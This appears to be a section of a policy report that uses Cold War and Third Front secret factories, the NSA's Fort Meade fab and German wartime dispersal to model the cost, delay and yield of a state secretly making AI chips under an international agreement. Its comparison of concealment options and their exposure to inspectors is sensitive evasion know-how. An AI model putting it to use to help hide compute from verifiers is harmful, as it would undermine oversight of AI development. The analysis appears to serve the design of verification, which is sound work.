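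Naughton's *The Third Front* (1988) dates the main investment programme to 1964–1971. Meyskens estimates that 15 million workers took part and that nearly 400 state companies moved from coastal cities to secret mountain sites. Meyskens puts the cost at 20.5 billion yuan, but the decimal point is probably misplaced and the true figure about 205 billion. Meyskens also writes that the Third Front cost more than the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap Forward combined, and the First Five-Year Plan alone cost over 50 billion. The higher figure would also fit a remark Naughton recalls in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* (2024), by a Chinese economist who thought the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the programme.

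### Choosing a hidden site

The Third Front's rule was to build in places that were "mountainous, dispersed and hidden", as Batson (2020) translates it in *China’s security fears and the Cold War economy*. Naughton reports that most of the large inland projects went to remote mountain areas and that builders put some underground or in caves, as with the 816 plutonium plant.

Officials applied the rule unevenly. Hu, in *三线建设初期的工厂筹建*, a study of one factory's archive, explains that officials at a government meeting in August 1964 reserved the strictest version for a few advanced defence projects but did not specify which ones. Factory managers and local army officers had to argue over which projects qualified.

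The factory in Hu's study, plant 4504 in Hubei province, made production equipment for the electronics industry. One manager told the provincial military command that the plant needed only ordinary secrecy and should be fairly close to a railway or road. An officer answered that railways and roads were military targets, and the manager had to apologise for his attitude. The search team rejected a flat site because bombers might attack the electrical substation there, and another because a bombed dam could flood it. The team chose a hilly site 15 kilometres from the county town.

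An older plant in Shaanxi province sent more than 400 technicians and workers, which was still too few. By October 1970, nearly 1,400 employees and relatives were living at the site without enough winter supplies. Managers found that 90 tonnes of cement and 34 tonnes of steel had gone missing. The new factory started regular production in 1972, moved to the city of Xiangyang early in the reform period and went bankrupt in 2005.

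Much of this trouble came from haste. The managers decided to finish their first machine before 4 May 1970, although they had no workshop to build it in. But the argument over the site could easily recur in a secret fab project, because security officers can always ask for a more hidden location and do not have to make the factory work there.

### Electronics plants in the mountains

China's electronics ministry began its inland programme in 1965. *中国半导体工业技术体系的起步与成长（1949—1978）* (Wu and Qian, 2021) lists a new semiconductor factory at Duyun in Guizhou, another in a ravine at Qingchuan in Sichuan, and a plant at Tianshui in Gansu that the ministry converted to making integrated circuits. In 1968, Sichuan gained China's first institute devoted to integrated circuits. The number of electronics companies in China rose from 461 in 1965 to 2,531 in 1970, although most of the new ones belonged to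 local governments and many had nothing to do with the Third Front.

Wu and Qian judge the results harshly. The relocated plants made many faulty products. Their experienced engineers had to split their time between old and new sites, and the mountains cut the plants off from their usual suppliers, so they had to rely on whatever factories were nearby. Qingchuan had very poor transport and lay in an earthquake zone.

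Company accounts support this. In 1965, electronics companies under the central government took an average of 248 days to turn over their working capital, that is, to spend it on materials and wages and earn it back through sales. The average rose to 712 days in 1968 and was still 700 in 1973. Such long delays suggest that materials and unfinished or unsold goods were piling up.

The main electronics complex in Guizhou was Base 083, a group of military factories around the towns of Kaili and Duyun. Naughton writes that the ministry controlled nearly all of China's scarce electronics expertise and ran the base itself, but that the project met "immense obstacles". Some of the factories quickly opened offices in Shenzhen when it became a special economic zone in 1980. The base later moved many factories to the suburbs of Guiyang, the provincial capital, renamed itself Zhenhua and transferred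 substantial operations to Shenzhen. Its headquarters, still in Guiyang, moved to a technology park there in November 2023, according to China Daily's *Electronic component core supplier relocates to Guiyang HIDZ* (2023).

The Duyun chip factory also left for Guiyang. Its successor, Zhenhua Fengguang Semiconductor, sells mainly to defence and aerospace customers and has traded on the Shanghai stock exchange since 2022. Base 083 therefore produced a lasting chip business, but one that did well only after it moved to a city.

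When the government wanted a modern chip line in 1976, it put the line in Beijing. Wu and Qian report that it spent 49 million yuan on a 5,000 m² clean building, the same size as the small line's cleanroom, and on a production line assembled from imported machines. The institute in Sichuan helped build the line.

### Zelenograd and the closed cities

Two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, helped create Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's main microelectronics centre. Barr moved to Europe in 1948 and disappeared from Paris in 1950. Sarant fled the United States the same year, around the time of the Rosenberg spy arrests. Asia Times (2022) reports that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted their proposal and made Zelenograd the centre of the effort to catch up in electronics. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online history, dates the founding decree to 8 August 1962 and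 describes Zelenograd as a closed city.

"Closed" could mean several things in the Soviet Union.

| Restriction | Who could not enter | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed town | Anyone without a pass, including Soviet citizens | Zheleznogorsk and other nuclear towns |
| City barred to foreigners | Foreigners without special permission | Gorky, Zelenograd |
| Secret plant in an open city | Anyone without a pass to the plant | Chip factories in Leningrad, Minsk and Riga |

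Zelenograd was a district of Moscow that Soviet citizens could reach by commuter train, although its institutes had guards and required passes. The Russian law of 1992 that defines closed towns does not cover it. (It is easily confused with Zelenogorsk, a closed Siberian town that enriches uranium.) No major Soviet chip factory seems to have been in a fully closed town, so the success of the nuclear towns is weak evidence of how well a state could make chips in one.

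### Yield, supply and the lag behind the United States

The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) describes a large Soviet chip industry that mainly served the military, with yields and quality far below Western levels. With American equipment and methods, the same floor space could have produced more than ten times as much. The CIA put the United States at least three to four years ahead in volume production.

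Part of the Soviet lag came from a decision to copy Western chips. The CIA estimated that Soviet engineers needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and start pilot production.

In the same study, American managers mostly sought technical knowledge and information about what customers wanted, while Soviet managers spent most of their effort on getting equipment, materials and workers, because deliveries were often late, of poor quality or wrong. Soviet customers had to take whatever the plant made, so its engineers heard little about the faults. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) cites two other problems, disputes between ministries and official worries that computers would loosen control over information.

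Secrecy also affected who could work in the industry. According to Asia Times, Barr brought many Jewish engineers to Zelenograd, a classified area where Jews usually had trouble finding jobs. After Khrushchev lost power in 1964, his successors purged Barr and the other Jewish engineers, whom they regarded as unreliable.

Western export controls then limited what equipment the plants could buy. The intelligence study attached to *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* describes two large Soviet programmes to acquire Western technology, one to improve weapons and the machines that made them, and another that diverted traded goods to build up whole industries, including microelectronics.

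Poor yields did not prevent large output. An earlier CIA report on NII-160, a Soviet institute that made vacuum tubes, gives reject rates of at least 40 to 60 percent, and 90 percent for one type in 1951, but the institute was making about 500,000 tubes a month in 1952. The Soviet military also reduced the effect of the lag by putting new chips into weapons while the chips were still prototypes, whereas the United States usually waited for full production. The CIA thought this made it harder for Soviet engineers to improve the chips' design and production later. A secret AI project could similarly use each batch of chips as soon as it worked.

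### What American intelligence knew

American analysts located many of these sites. The CIA's *Novosibirsk Electronics Research Institute 617* (1970) is based on overhead images of a Soviet institute that the analysts knew by its number. The agency's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimates that the Soviet Union produced about 800 computers in 1970, compared with 16,000 in the United States, and notes that the Soviet machines used obsolescent transistors.

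The CIA's *Duanzeguo (Tuan-tse-kou) Radar Production Plant* (1980) describes a factory in China's interior, about 22 kilometres from Zunyi in Guizhou, with two manufacturing areas joined by tunnels. The plant was nearly finished when CIA analysts first saw it, and most of its buildings looked complete in March 1974. The first missile-guidance radar appeared on the test ground in August 1977. Two years later, analysts counted five radar bases there and concluded that the plant was probably in series production, making perhaps 10 to 12 radars a year.

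They could work this out because radars are large and have to be tested outdoors. They had never seen radars or electronic equipment in one of the two manufacturing areas, which had 22,541 m² of floor space, slightly more than the small line would need across all its levels. A month of the small line's output fits in a van, so images like these could have shown a chip plant's buildings for years without revealing its product.

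The secrecy worked much better against the Chinese public than against American analysts, who had written a report on a "strategic industrial complex" around Zunyi by July 1975. According to Meyskens, the words "Third Front construction" did not appear in the *People's Daily* until January 1978. Workers had orders not to talk about the programme, and most people who knew of it would have pretended not to.

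American knowledge also had large gaps. Investigators lost track of Barr and Sarant in 1950, and an émigré scholar identified them as founders of Soviet microelectronics only in the early 1980s. The accuracy of the CIA's estimates of yield and output is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have checked them systematically against Soviet factory records. The tenfold figure is especially uncertain, since it depends on a guess about what the same buildings could have produced with different machines.

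### Separating secrecy from the other causes

The Soviet record suggests that secrecy was not the main reason Soviet electronics lagged. In the CIA's 1987 comparison, the Soviet telephone system was about 20 years behind, roughly at the American level of the mid-1960s, and the first flexible manufacturing systems had arrived about a decade late. Both were much less secret than military chips, which lagged by only a few years. Chips had priority for money and stolen technology, so the comparison does not prove that secrecy was harmless, but central planning clearly held back the open industries as well.

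Zelenograd was on the edge of Moscow, so distance from the capital does not explain the Soviet lag either. Remoteness mattered more in China, but it was far from the only cause. In 1977, the physicist Wang Shouwu told a meeting chaired by Deng Xiaoping that China's 600 or so semiconductor factories together made less than a tenth as many integrated circuits in a year as one Japanese factory with 2,000 workers made in a month. The Chinese factories included the leading plants in Beijing and Shanghai, which had the best access to skilled staff and suppliers.

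Political campaigns caused much of the damage in the cities. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Chinese Semiconductors under the Cultural Revolution* describes a Beijing workshop where 60 housewives had made household chimneys or spinning machines before the authorities turned it into a semiconductor factory. Wu and Qian give more weight to the neglect of civilian customers. Military buyers wanted proven, reliable parts and often preferred single transistors, while Western chipmakers were selling integrated circuits to consumers and investing the profits in better circuits.

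The accounts of the central electronics companies offer some evidence that location had a separate effect. Capital turned over most slowly in 1968, when the Cultural Revolution was at its most violent, but turnover was almost as slow in 1973, when the country was calmer. This suggests a more lasting problem, which could be that plants were scattered and had poor transport. The evidence is weak because the figures do not separate mountain plants from urban ones.

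| Cause of poor results | Evidence | Would a hidden AI chip fab face it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remoteness | Chinese plants lost suppliers and skilled staff, then moved to cities | Only if the state chose a remote site |
| Secrecy | Vetting excluded good engineers, and plants had little outside contact | Yes, probably more severely |
| Central planning | Open Soviet industries lagged too | Partly, though it could copy a commercial company's process |
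| Political upheaval | China turned untrained workshops into chip factories | Not necessarily |
| Embargo | Soviet plants relied on copied designs and diverted equipment | Yes, if an agreement controlled chipmaking machines |

### The case that both programmes succeeded

Defenders of the Third Front judge it as insurance. China faced two nuclear powers, and a reserve industry might have let it keep fighting after losing the coast. No invasion came, so nobody can say whether the factories would have served that purpose. But Naughton writes that they never provided any concrete military benefit, that many produced nothing, and that others assembled tiny batches largely by hand.

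Some Third Front plants lasted, however. Guiyang Daily (2026) celebrates an aviation plant in Guizhou that planners sited by the mountain rule in 1965 and that still operates. The neighbouring 061 Base, also in Guizhou, became a missile and space group with 23 specialised factories and about 30,000 staff, according to FAS's *China Jiangnan Space Industry Company Group*. Chongqing Daily's *西南铝：锻造出大批“国之重器* (2024) quotes an engineer at a Third Front aluminium company who says it supplies more than half the aluminium in China's C919 airliner. Huatian, one of the country's largest chip packaging firms, grew out of an electronics plant near Tianshui.

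These examples are plants that survived, and local newspapers have little reason to write about others, such as plant 4504. Several of them also make large metal products, which are less vulnerable than chips to dust, unreliable power or a missing chemical. Even so, they show that a state willing to fund such plants for decades can build real skills in unpromising places.

Zelenograd was arguably more successful. The Soviet Union obtained enough chips for its missiles, aircraft and submarines despite an embargo, and the town is still the centre of Russian chipmaking. A government that mainly wanted weapons could tolerate poor yields and being a few years behind. A state that wanted secret AI chips might tolerate them too, if an agreement froze everyone else's technology.

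### What has changed

The chips of that period were far simpler than today's. In 1987, Soviet factories were struggling with the yield of 64-kilobit memory chips and had just begun making 256-kilobit ones. Such chips need about one transistor per bit, so an H100 has some 300,000 times as many transistors as a 256-kilobit chip. A chip of the early 1970s took perhaps five to ten exposures, compared with about 100 for a 7 nm processor, so a mountain workshop could make a few usable ones with equipment that would be useless today.

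Satellites have improved too. In the early 1970s, American reconnaissance satellites dropped their film to Earth in capsules, and analysts could wait months for a clear picture of a cloudy province like Guizhou. Commercial satellites now photograph most of the world's land every day, and radar satellites can image the ground through cloud. Analysts noticed Iran's tunnels at Behjatabad less than a year after work began, but didn't spot the Duanzeguo plant until it was almost finished.

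Remoteness is less of a handicap than it was. Guizhou now has motorways and high-speed railways, and a factory there can receive parts from the coast in a day or two. But a modern fab needs far more from outside than plant 4504 did, including resist that keeps for only about a year and spare parts from a few specialised companies. Good roads would help only if those suppliers were willing to deliver to a site the state did not acknowledge.

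## What concealment costs in money, time and yield

The mountain locations of the Third Front's plants led to faulty products and slow production. A secret AI chip fab would have similar problems, some much larger than others. A rough cost model helps to tell the larger ones from the smaller.

### Cost per working chip

The average cost of a working processor is

c = (K / L + R) / (W × N × Y)

where K is the cost of building and equipping the fab, L is the number of years it runs, R is its yearly running cost, W is the number of wafers it makes a year, N is the number of candidate dies per wafer and Y is the yield.

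Equipment makes up most of K, with McGuire putting its share at 70 to 80 percent for an advanced fab. The total is less certain. *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, in American Affairs, estimates $20 billion to $30 billion for a leading-edge plant that makes 100,000 wafers a month. At the same cost per wafer, the large fab, which makes 30,000, would be $6 billion to $9 billion. But TSMC first budgeted $12 billion for only 20,000 wafers a month in Arizona. A reasonable guess for the large fab is $10 billion.

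If three-quarters of that pays for 1,200 tools, each costs a little over $6 million. At the same price, the small line's 150 tools would cost about $1 billion, and its building and utilities might add $300 million. The small line's running cost in the table is the sum of four guesses: $35 million for wages, $7 million for electricity, $36 million for materials, and $50 million for parts and maintenance.

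| | Large fab | Small line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | $10 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Investment per year, over five years | $2 billion | $260 million |
| Running cost per year | $1.2 billion | $130 million |
| Wafers per year | 360,000 | 12,000 |
| Cost per wafer | $8,900 | $32,500 |
| Cost per H100-sized processor at 44% yield | $320 | $1,200 |
| Cost per H100-sized processor at 20% yield | $710 | $2,600 |

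Memory and packaging would cost extra. The large fab's cost per wafer is about half TSMC's price, which is plausible because TSMC is very profitable.

Making fewer wafers raises the cost of each chip almost fourfold, before any spending on secrecy. American Affairs explains that spare machines take up a larger share of a small fab's budget. TSMC calls a plant that makes 10,000 wafers a month a "mini-fab" with high operating costs and slow production. The small line would make a tenth as many. A fall in yield from 44 to 20 percent, roughly the gap between TSMC and SMIC, then more than doubles the cost of each chip.

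### What burial adds to the bill

During the Cold War, American defence planners estimated that a precision manufacturing plant would cost 19 percent more to build in an existing mine than above ground, and 44 percent more in a new excavation. For a chemical plant, the increases were 34 and 60 percent. Running costs would be only 2 to 6 percent higher. Watson, Kammer and colleagues (1975), in *Underground nuclear power plant siting*, estimated that putting a large nuclear power plant in rock caverns would add less than 10 percent to its cost if the geology was good.

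A fab shares features with both kinds of factory in the Cold War estimates. If burial added 60 percent to the cost of the small line's building and utilities, that would add $180 million. Even if burial doubled their cost, the cost of each processor would rise only from $2,600 to about $3,000, because the machines cost the same above or below ground.

Germany fared much worse in the Second World War. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), based on captured records and interviews with German managers, includes Messerschmitt's comparison of two hidden aircraft plants. The company built a wooden factory under the trees at Gauting in two months for 700,000 Reichsmarks. It spent 4.1 million on tunnels at Kematen, which after ten months were still unfinished and had less than half of Gauting's working space. Each square foot of working space cost 13 times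 as much at Kematen as at Gauting.

That ratio is a poor guide to a fab, because a wooden shed is about the cheapest factory to build, while a cleanroom is expensive anywhere. Germany also dug in a hurry and used forced labour for much of the tunnelling. The survey's description of conditions inside is more relevant. One engine maker moved into a poorly ventilated salt mine, where humidity corroded its precision machine tools. In a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, Daimler-Benz had damp machines, power cuts, sick workers and a rockfall that killed people. Its managers concluded that an underground plant needed at least its own power and water.

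A Junkers plant in another salt mine had none of these problems, apart from a lift that was too small for the shifts of workers. Good ventilation and a dry site seem to explain most of the difference, and a state that planned its fab in peacetime could arrange both.

### What Germany lost by dispersing

In February 1944, Germany ordered its whole aircraft industry to disperse. The official in charge wanted to divide 27 main plants into 729 small ones and had reached about 300 by the end of the war.

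According to the survey, Germany made 53,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, and bombing kept it from making another 18,000. The survey attributes about half of that shortfall, roughly 13 percent of what the industry could have made, to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. A senior German official estimated that dispersed production needed 20 percent more workers, mainly to move, inspect and keep track of parts. Production runs also became shorter, and there were too few experienced managers. Moving Junkers's engine production into tunnels set it back by three months.

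These losses were small partly because the industry had at least twice the plant and equipment it needed before the main bombing campaign, so it could build up stocks of parts before each move. Aircraft wings can also be moved by lorry and stored in a shed for a week, but half-finished wafers cannot, so 13 percent is better read as a minimum for a fab split across several sites.

In return, Germany gained real secrecy. The Allies never found the exact location of any forest factory, and they estimated Germany's 1944 output at 22,440 aircraft when the air force received 39,807. According to the survey, dispersal probably did not reduce total output, because bombing would likely have destroyed at least as much production if the factories had stayed where they were. A state hiding from inspectors has no such losses to avoid, so the inefficiency would simply reduce its output.

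### Lost service and spare parts

American toolmakers stopped all on-site and remote support at China's advanced fabs after the United States restricted it. McGuire reports that SMIC's most advanced plant still kept running, expanded and improved its yields, using tools and maintenance from companies in allied countries. He thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners working without ASML.

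He was arguing for tighter controls, and he testified before China began making its own immersion scanners. Even so, a secret fab would be worse off than SMIC, because it could not openly call any supplier. It would have to accept long stoppages and buy extra machines to strip for parts.

No fab has published figures for operating like this. If the small line were idle for six weeks to four months a year, each processor would cost 14 to 50 percent more. Spending another $100–200 million on spare tools would add 5 to 10 percent. Lost service could therefore easily cost more than building underground.

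### How long open fabs take

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying there were too few skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Volume production began in late 2024, about three and a half years after construction started. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older chips, took 32 months. Both fabs used processes that TSMC already ran elsewhere, and TSMC had full support from its suppliers.

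Developing a new process can take much longer. Intel's 10 nm process reached volume production about three years late, even though Intel had plenty of money and decades of experience, and could hire whomever it liked. American Affairs reports that Intel closed its first contract chipmaking business in 2018 amid these delays, and that by April 2024 outside manufacturers were making about 30 percent of the silicon in Intel's chips.

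A secret fab in an existing building might produce its first useful chips in two or three years. A new cavern would add two to four years of digging and lining before the tools could arrive. The Swedish aircraft maker Saab started building an underground factory beneath its plant in Linköping in March 1943 because it feared air raids. The factory was ready in December 1945, after the war had ended.

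Delay costs fairly little money. If the small line's tools stood idle for a year, the state would lose perhaps $100 million in interest and wages. But it would also make up to 150,000 fewer processors.

### Learning from 1,000 wafers a month

A new process starts with many defects, and engineers remove the causes one by one. A common way to describe this is a learning curve,

D = D₁ × n⁻ᵇ

where D is the defect density, n is the number of wafers the fab has processed so far, in thousands, D₁ is the defect density after the first thousand and b sets how fast it falls. Suppose D₁ is 0.5 per cm² and each doubling of n removes 15 percent of the defects, so that b is 0.234. These values are guesses, but they take the large fab to about 0.1 after a million wafers. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) gives a similar figure, 0.09, for TSMC's 7 nm process.

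| Time in production | Small line: defects per cm² | Small line: yield of H100-sized dies | Large fab: defects per cm² | Large fab: yield of H100-sized dies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.50 | 2% | 0.23 | 16% |
| 1 year | 0.28 | 10% | 0.13 | 36% |
| 3 years | 0.22 | 17% | 0.10 | 45% |
| 5 years | 0.19 | 21% | 0.09 | 50% |

On this curve, the small line would need four years to reach 0.2 defects per cm². It would make about 51,000 working processors in its first year and 150,000 in its fifth. Its yield would average 15 percent over the five years, so each processor would cost about $3,500 instead of $2,600.

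The curve overstates how quickly the large fab would improve at first. It predicts that the fab would reach 0.2 in less than two months, but a wafer takes three months to finish, so the fab's engineers would not yet have tested a complete chip. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* also finds that yields improve because of deliberate engineering work, not simply because a fab makes more wafers. A state could therefore improve yields on its small line faster than the curve predicts by giving it unusually many good engineers and using more of its wafers for experiments.

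The same paper finds that some knowledge is lost when a process moves from a development site to a factory. Companies do better if the two are close together and have identical equipment. This favours a hidden hall beside a declared fab over a distant cavern. A new process also draws engineers away from existing ones, which might give inspectors a clue. If a 28 nm fab secretly started making 7 nm chips, its ordinary products might stop improving.

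Experience also carries over from one generation to the next. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that two quarters before mass production, TSMC's 2 nm process had fewer defects than its 3, 5 and 7 nm processes had at the same stage, even though it uses a new type of transistor. A secret team recruited from SMIC could bring some of that experience with it, but a team trained from scratch could not.

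The yields in the table may be too low, because the simple formula scatters defects at random. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses a model that allows for this:

Y = (1 + A × D / α)⁻ᵅ

A lower α means the defects are more clustered. With α at 2, an H100-sized die at 0.5 defects per cm² has an 11 percent chance of working, compared with 2 percent in the simple model.

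Smaller dies help too. After a year on the learning curve, the small line would get about 12 H100-equivalents from a wafer of 400 mm² dies like those in Huawei's Ascend 950, but 6.5 from a wafer of H100-sized dies. A state that expected a slow start would therefore do better to begin with a chip smaller than the largest it could print.

### The NSA's fab at Fort Meade

The US National Security Agency opened its own fab in 1990, and the chipmaker National Semiconductor operated it, according to Blessing (2025) in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*. Rhea's *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* describes the plant in the late 1990s. It had cost more than $200 million and had about 1,900 m² of cleanroom at the agency's headquarters in Maryland. It started 1,000 wafers a month, the same number as the small line, and each wafer was 150 mm across.

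The agency's marketing director said that yields were close to the industry average, at about 15 percent for large dies and 80 to 90 percent for small ones. If so, a small, secure plant can make chips about as well as a commercial one.

Keeping up with leading companies was harder. The fab's finest features were 0.5 micrometres wide when those companies were making chips at 0.25. The fab was producing around 150 designs at once, so it can't have made many of them in large numbers. The agency had been exhibiting at technical conferences since 1993 and was looking for customers elsewhere in government.

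By 2006, the first step in modernising the plant would have cost $1.7 billion, over eight times the original investment. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) says the agency could not afford this and commits to keeping the fab open until at least the end of that fiscal year. The agency had already turned to IBM for advanced chips, but Blessing explains that IBM later sold its fabs to GlobalFoundries, which gave up on chips below 12 nm in 2018. That left the Pentagon without a guaranteed source of the most advanced chips.

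The Fort Meade fab was legal, had American suppliers and had no inspectors to avoid, but it still fell behind the open industry within about ten years. A secret fab would fall behind faster if the industry kept advancing. Under an agreement that froze chip technology, it could keep making the same processor for as long as its machines lasted.

### Comparing the options

The next table applies the cost model to each way of hiding a fab. Output is measured in H100-sized dies and averaged over five years of production. Every range is a guess based on the assumptions in the last column. The figures for shared tools include $100 million a year in lost sales of 28 nm wafers, at $3,000 a wafer. The figures for a cover plant include losses of $20 million to $100 million a year on the declared product.

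| Option | Investment | Years to first useful chips | Working processors a year | Cost of each | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open small line, for comparison | $1.3 billion | 2–3 | 110,000–150,000 | $2,600–3,500 | 15–20% yield, no long stoppages |
| New cavern | $1.6–1.8 billion | 4–7 | 60,000–130,000 | $3,500–8,400 | 12–20% yield, running 8–10.5 months a year |
| Separate hall in a declared fab | $1.1–1.4 billion | 2–3 | 90,000–145,000 | $2,400–4,600 | 15–20% yield, some shared parts and engineers |
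| Shared tools in a declared fab | $0.2–0.4 billion | 1–2 | 60,000–110,000 | $1,700–3,600 | 12–20% yield, 700 wafers a month, 30 extra machines |
| Display or MEMS plant | $1.2–1.5 billion | 2–4 | 60,000–130,000 | $2,900–8,900 | 12–20% yield, running 8–10.5 months a year |
| Research pilot line | up to $0.2 billion | 0.5–2 | 4,000–45,000 | $700–30,000 | 2–20% yield, 300 wafers a month, tools already paid for |
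| Deposition, lithography and etching at three sites | $1.6–1.8 billion | 3–5 | 4,000–100,000 | $4,700 to over $100,000 | 16–84% of wafers survive transport, then 4.5–18% yield |

Using a declared fab's tools is the cheapest way to make chips in quantity, because the building, staff and suppliers' engineers are already there. It is also the option most exposed to inspectors. The main drawback of a cavern fab is the wait before it can produce chips. Its range of costs per chip overlaps with that of a fab that uses a display plant as cover.

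The ranges for the pilot line and the three-site process are wide because their yields are uncertain. An existing pilot line with a mature process would make chips cheaply, while one with an immature process would produce only a few thousand chips a year. For the three-site process, a yield at the lower end looks more likely because wafers would pick up dust in transit.

### Would a determined state care?

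Money alone seems unlikely to deter a government that thought AI was decisive. Five years of an underground production line would cost around $2.5 billion, which a large state could hide in its defence budget. In nearly every case in the table, each processor would cost far less than the $30,000 that an H100 sold for in 2025, even with memory and packaging included.

But spending more does little to get the state its chips sooner. A second cavern would double the output without bringing forward the first chip. High salaries can attract staff, but every new recruit is another person who might reveal the secret. Intel's trouble with its 10 nm process suggests that even a rich company cannot always fix a bad yield by spending more.

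If a state started digging on the day it signed an agreement, its underground fab would have made between 180,000 and 790,000 processors within ten years. By then, a hidden stock of 1.5 million chips might have shrunk to 520,000. The fab would produce nothing for the first four to seven years, but it would be a useful supplement late in a long agreement. A state that expected to win a secret AI race before the fab began producing would do better to spend the money on hiding more chips at the start.

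This changes if the state begins early. Before an agreement exists, the state could even run the fab openly enough to get help from suppliers. A state that foresaw the agreement eight years ahead could finish the digging, install the tools and work through the worst of the learning curve before inspectors arrived. After that, it would face only the continuing problems of poor service, scarce parts and a small line's low output.
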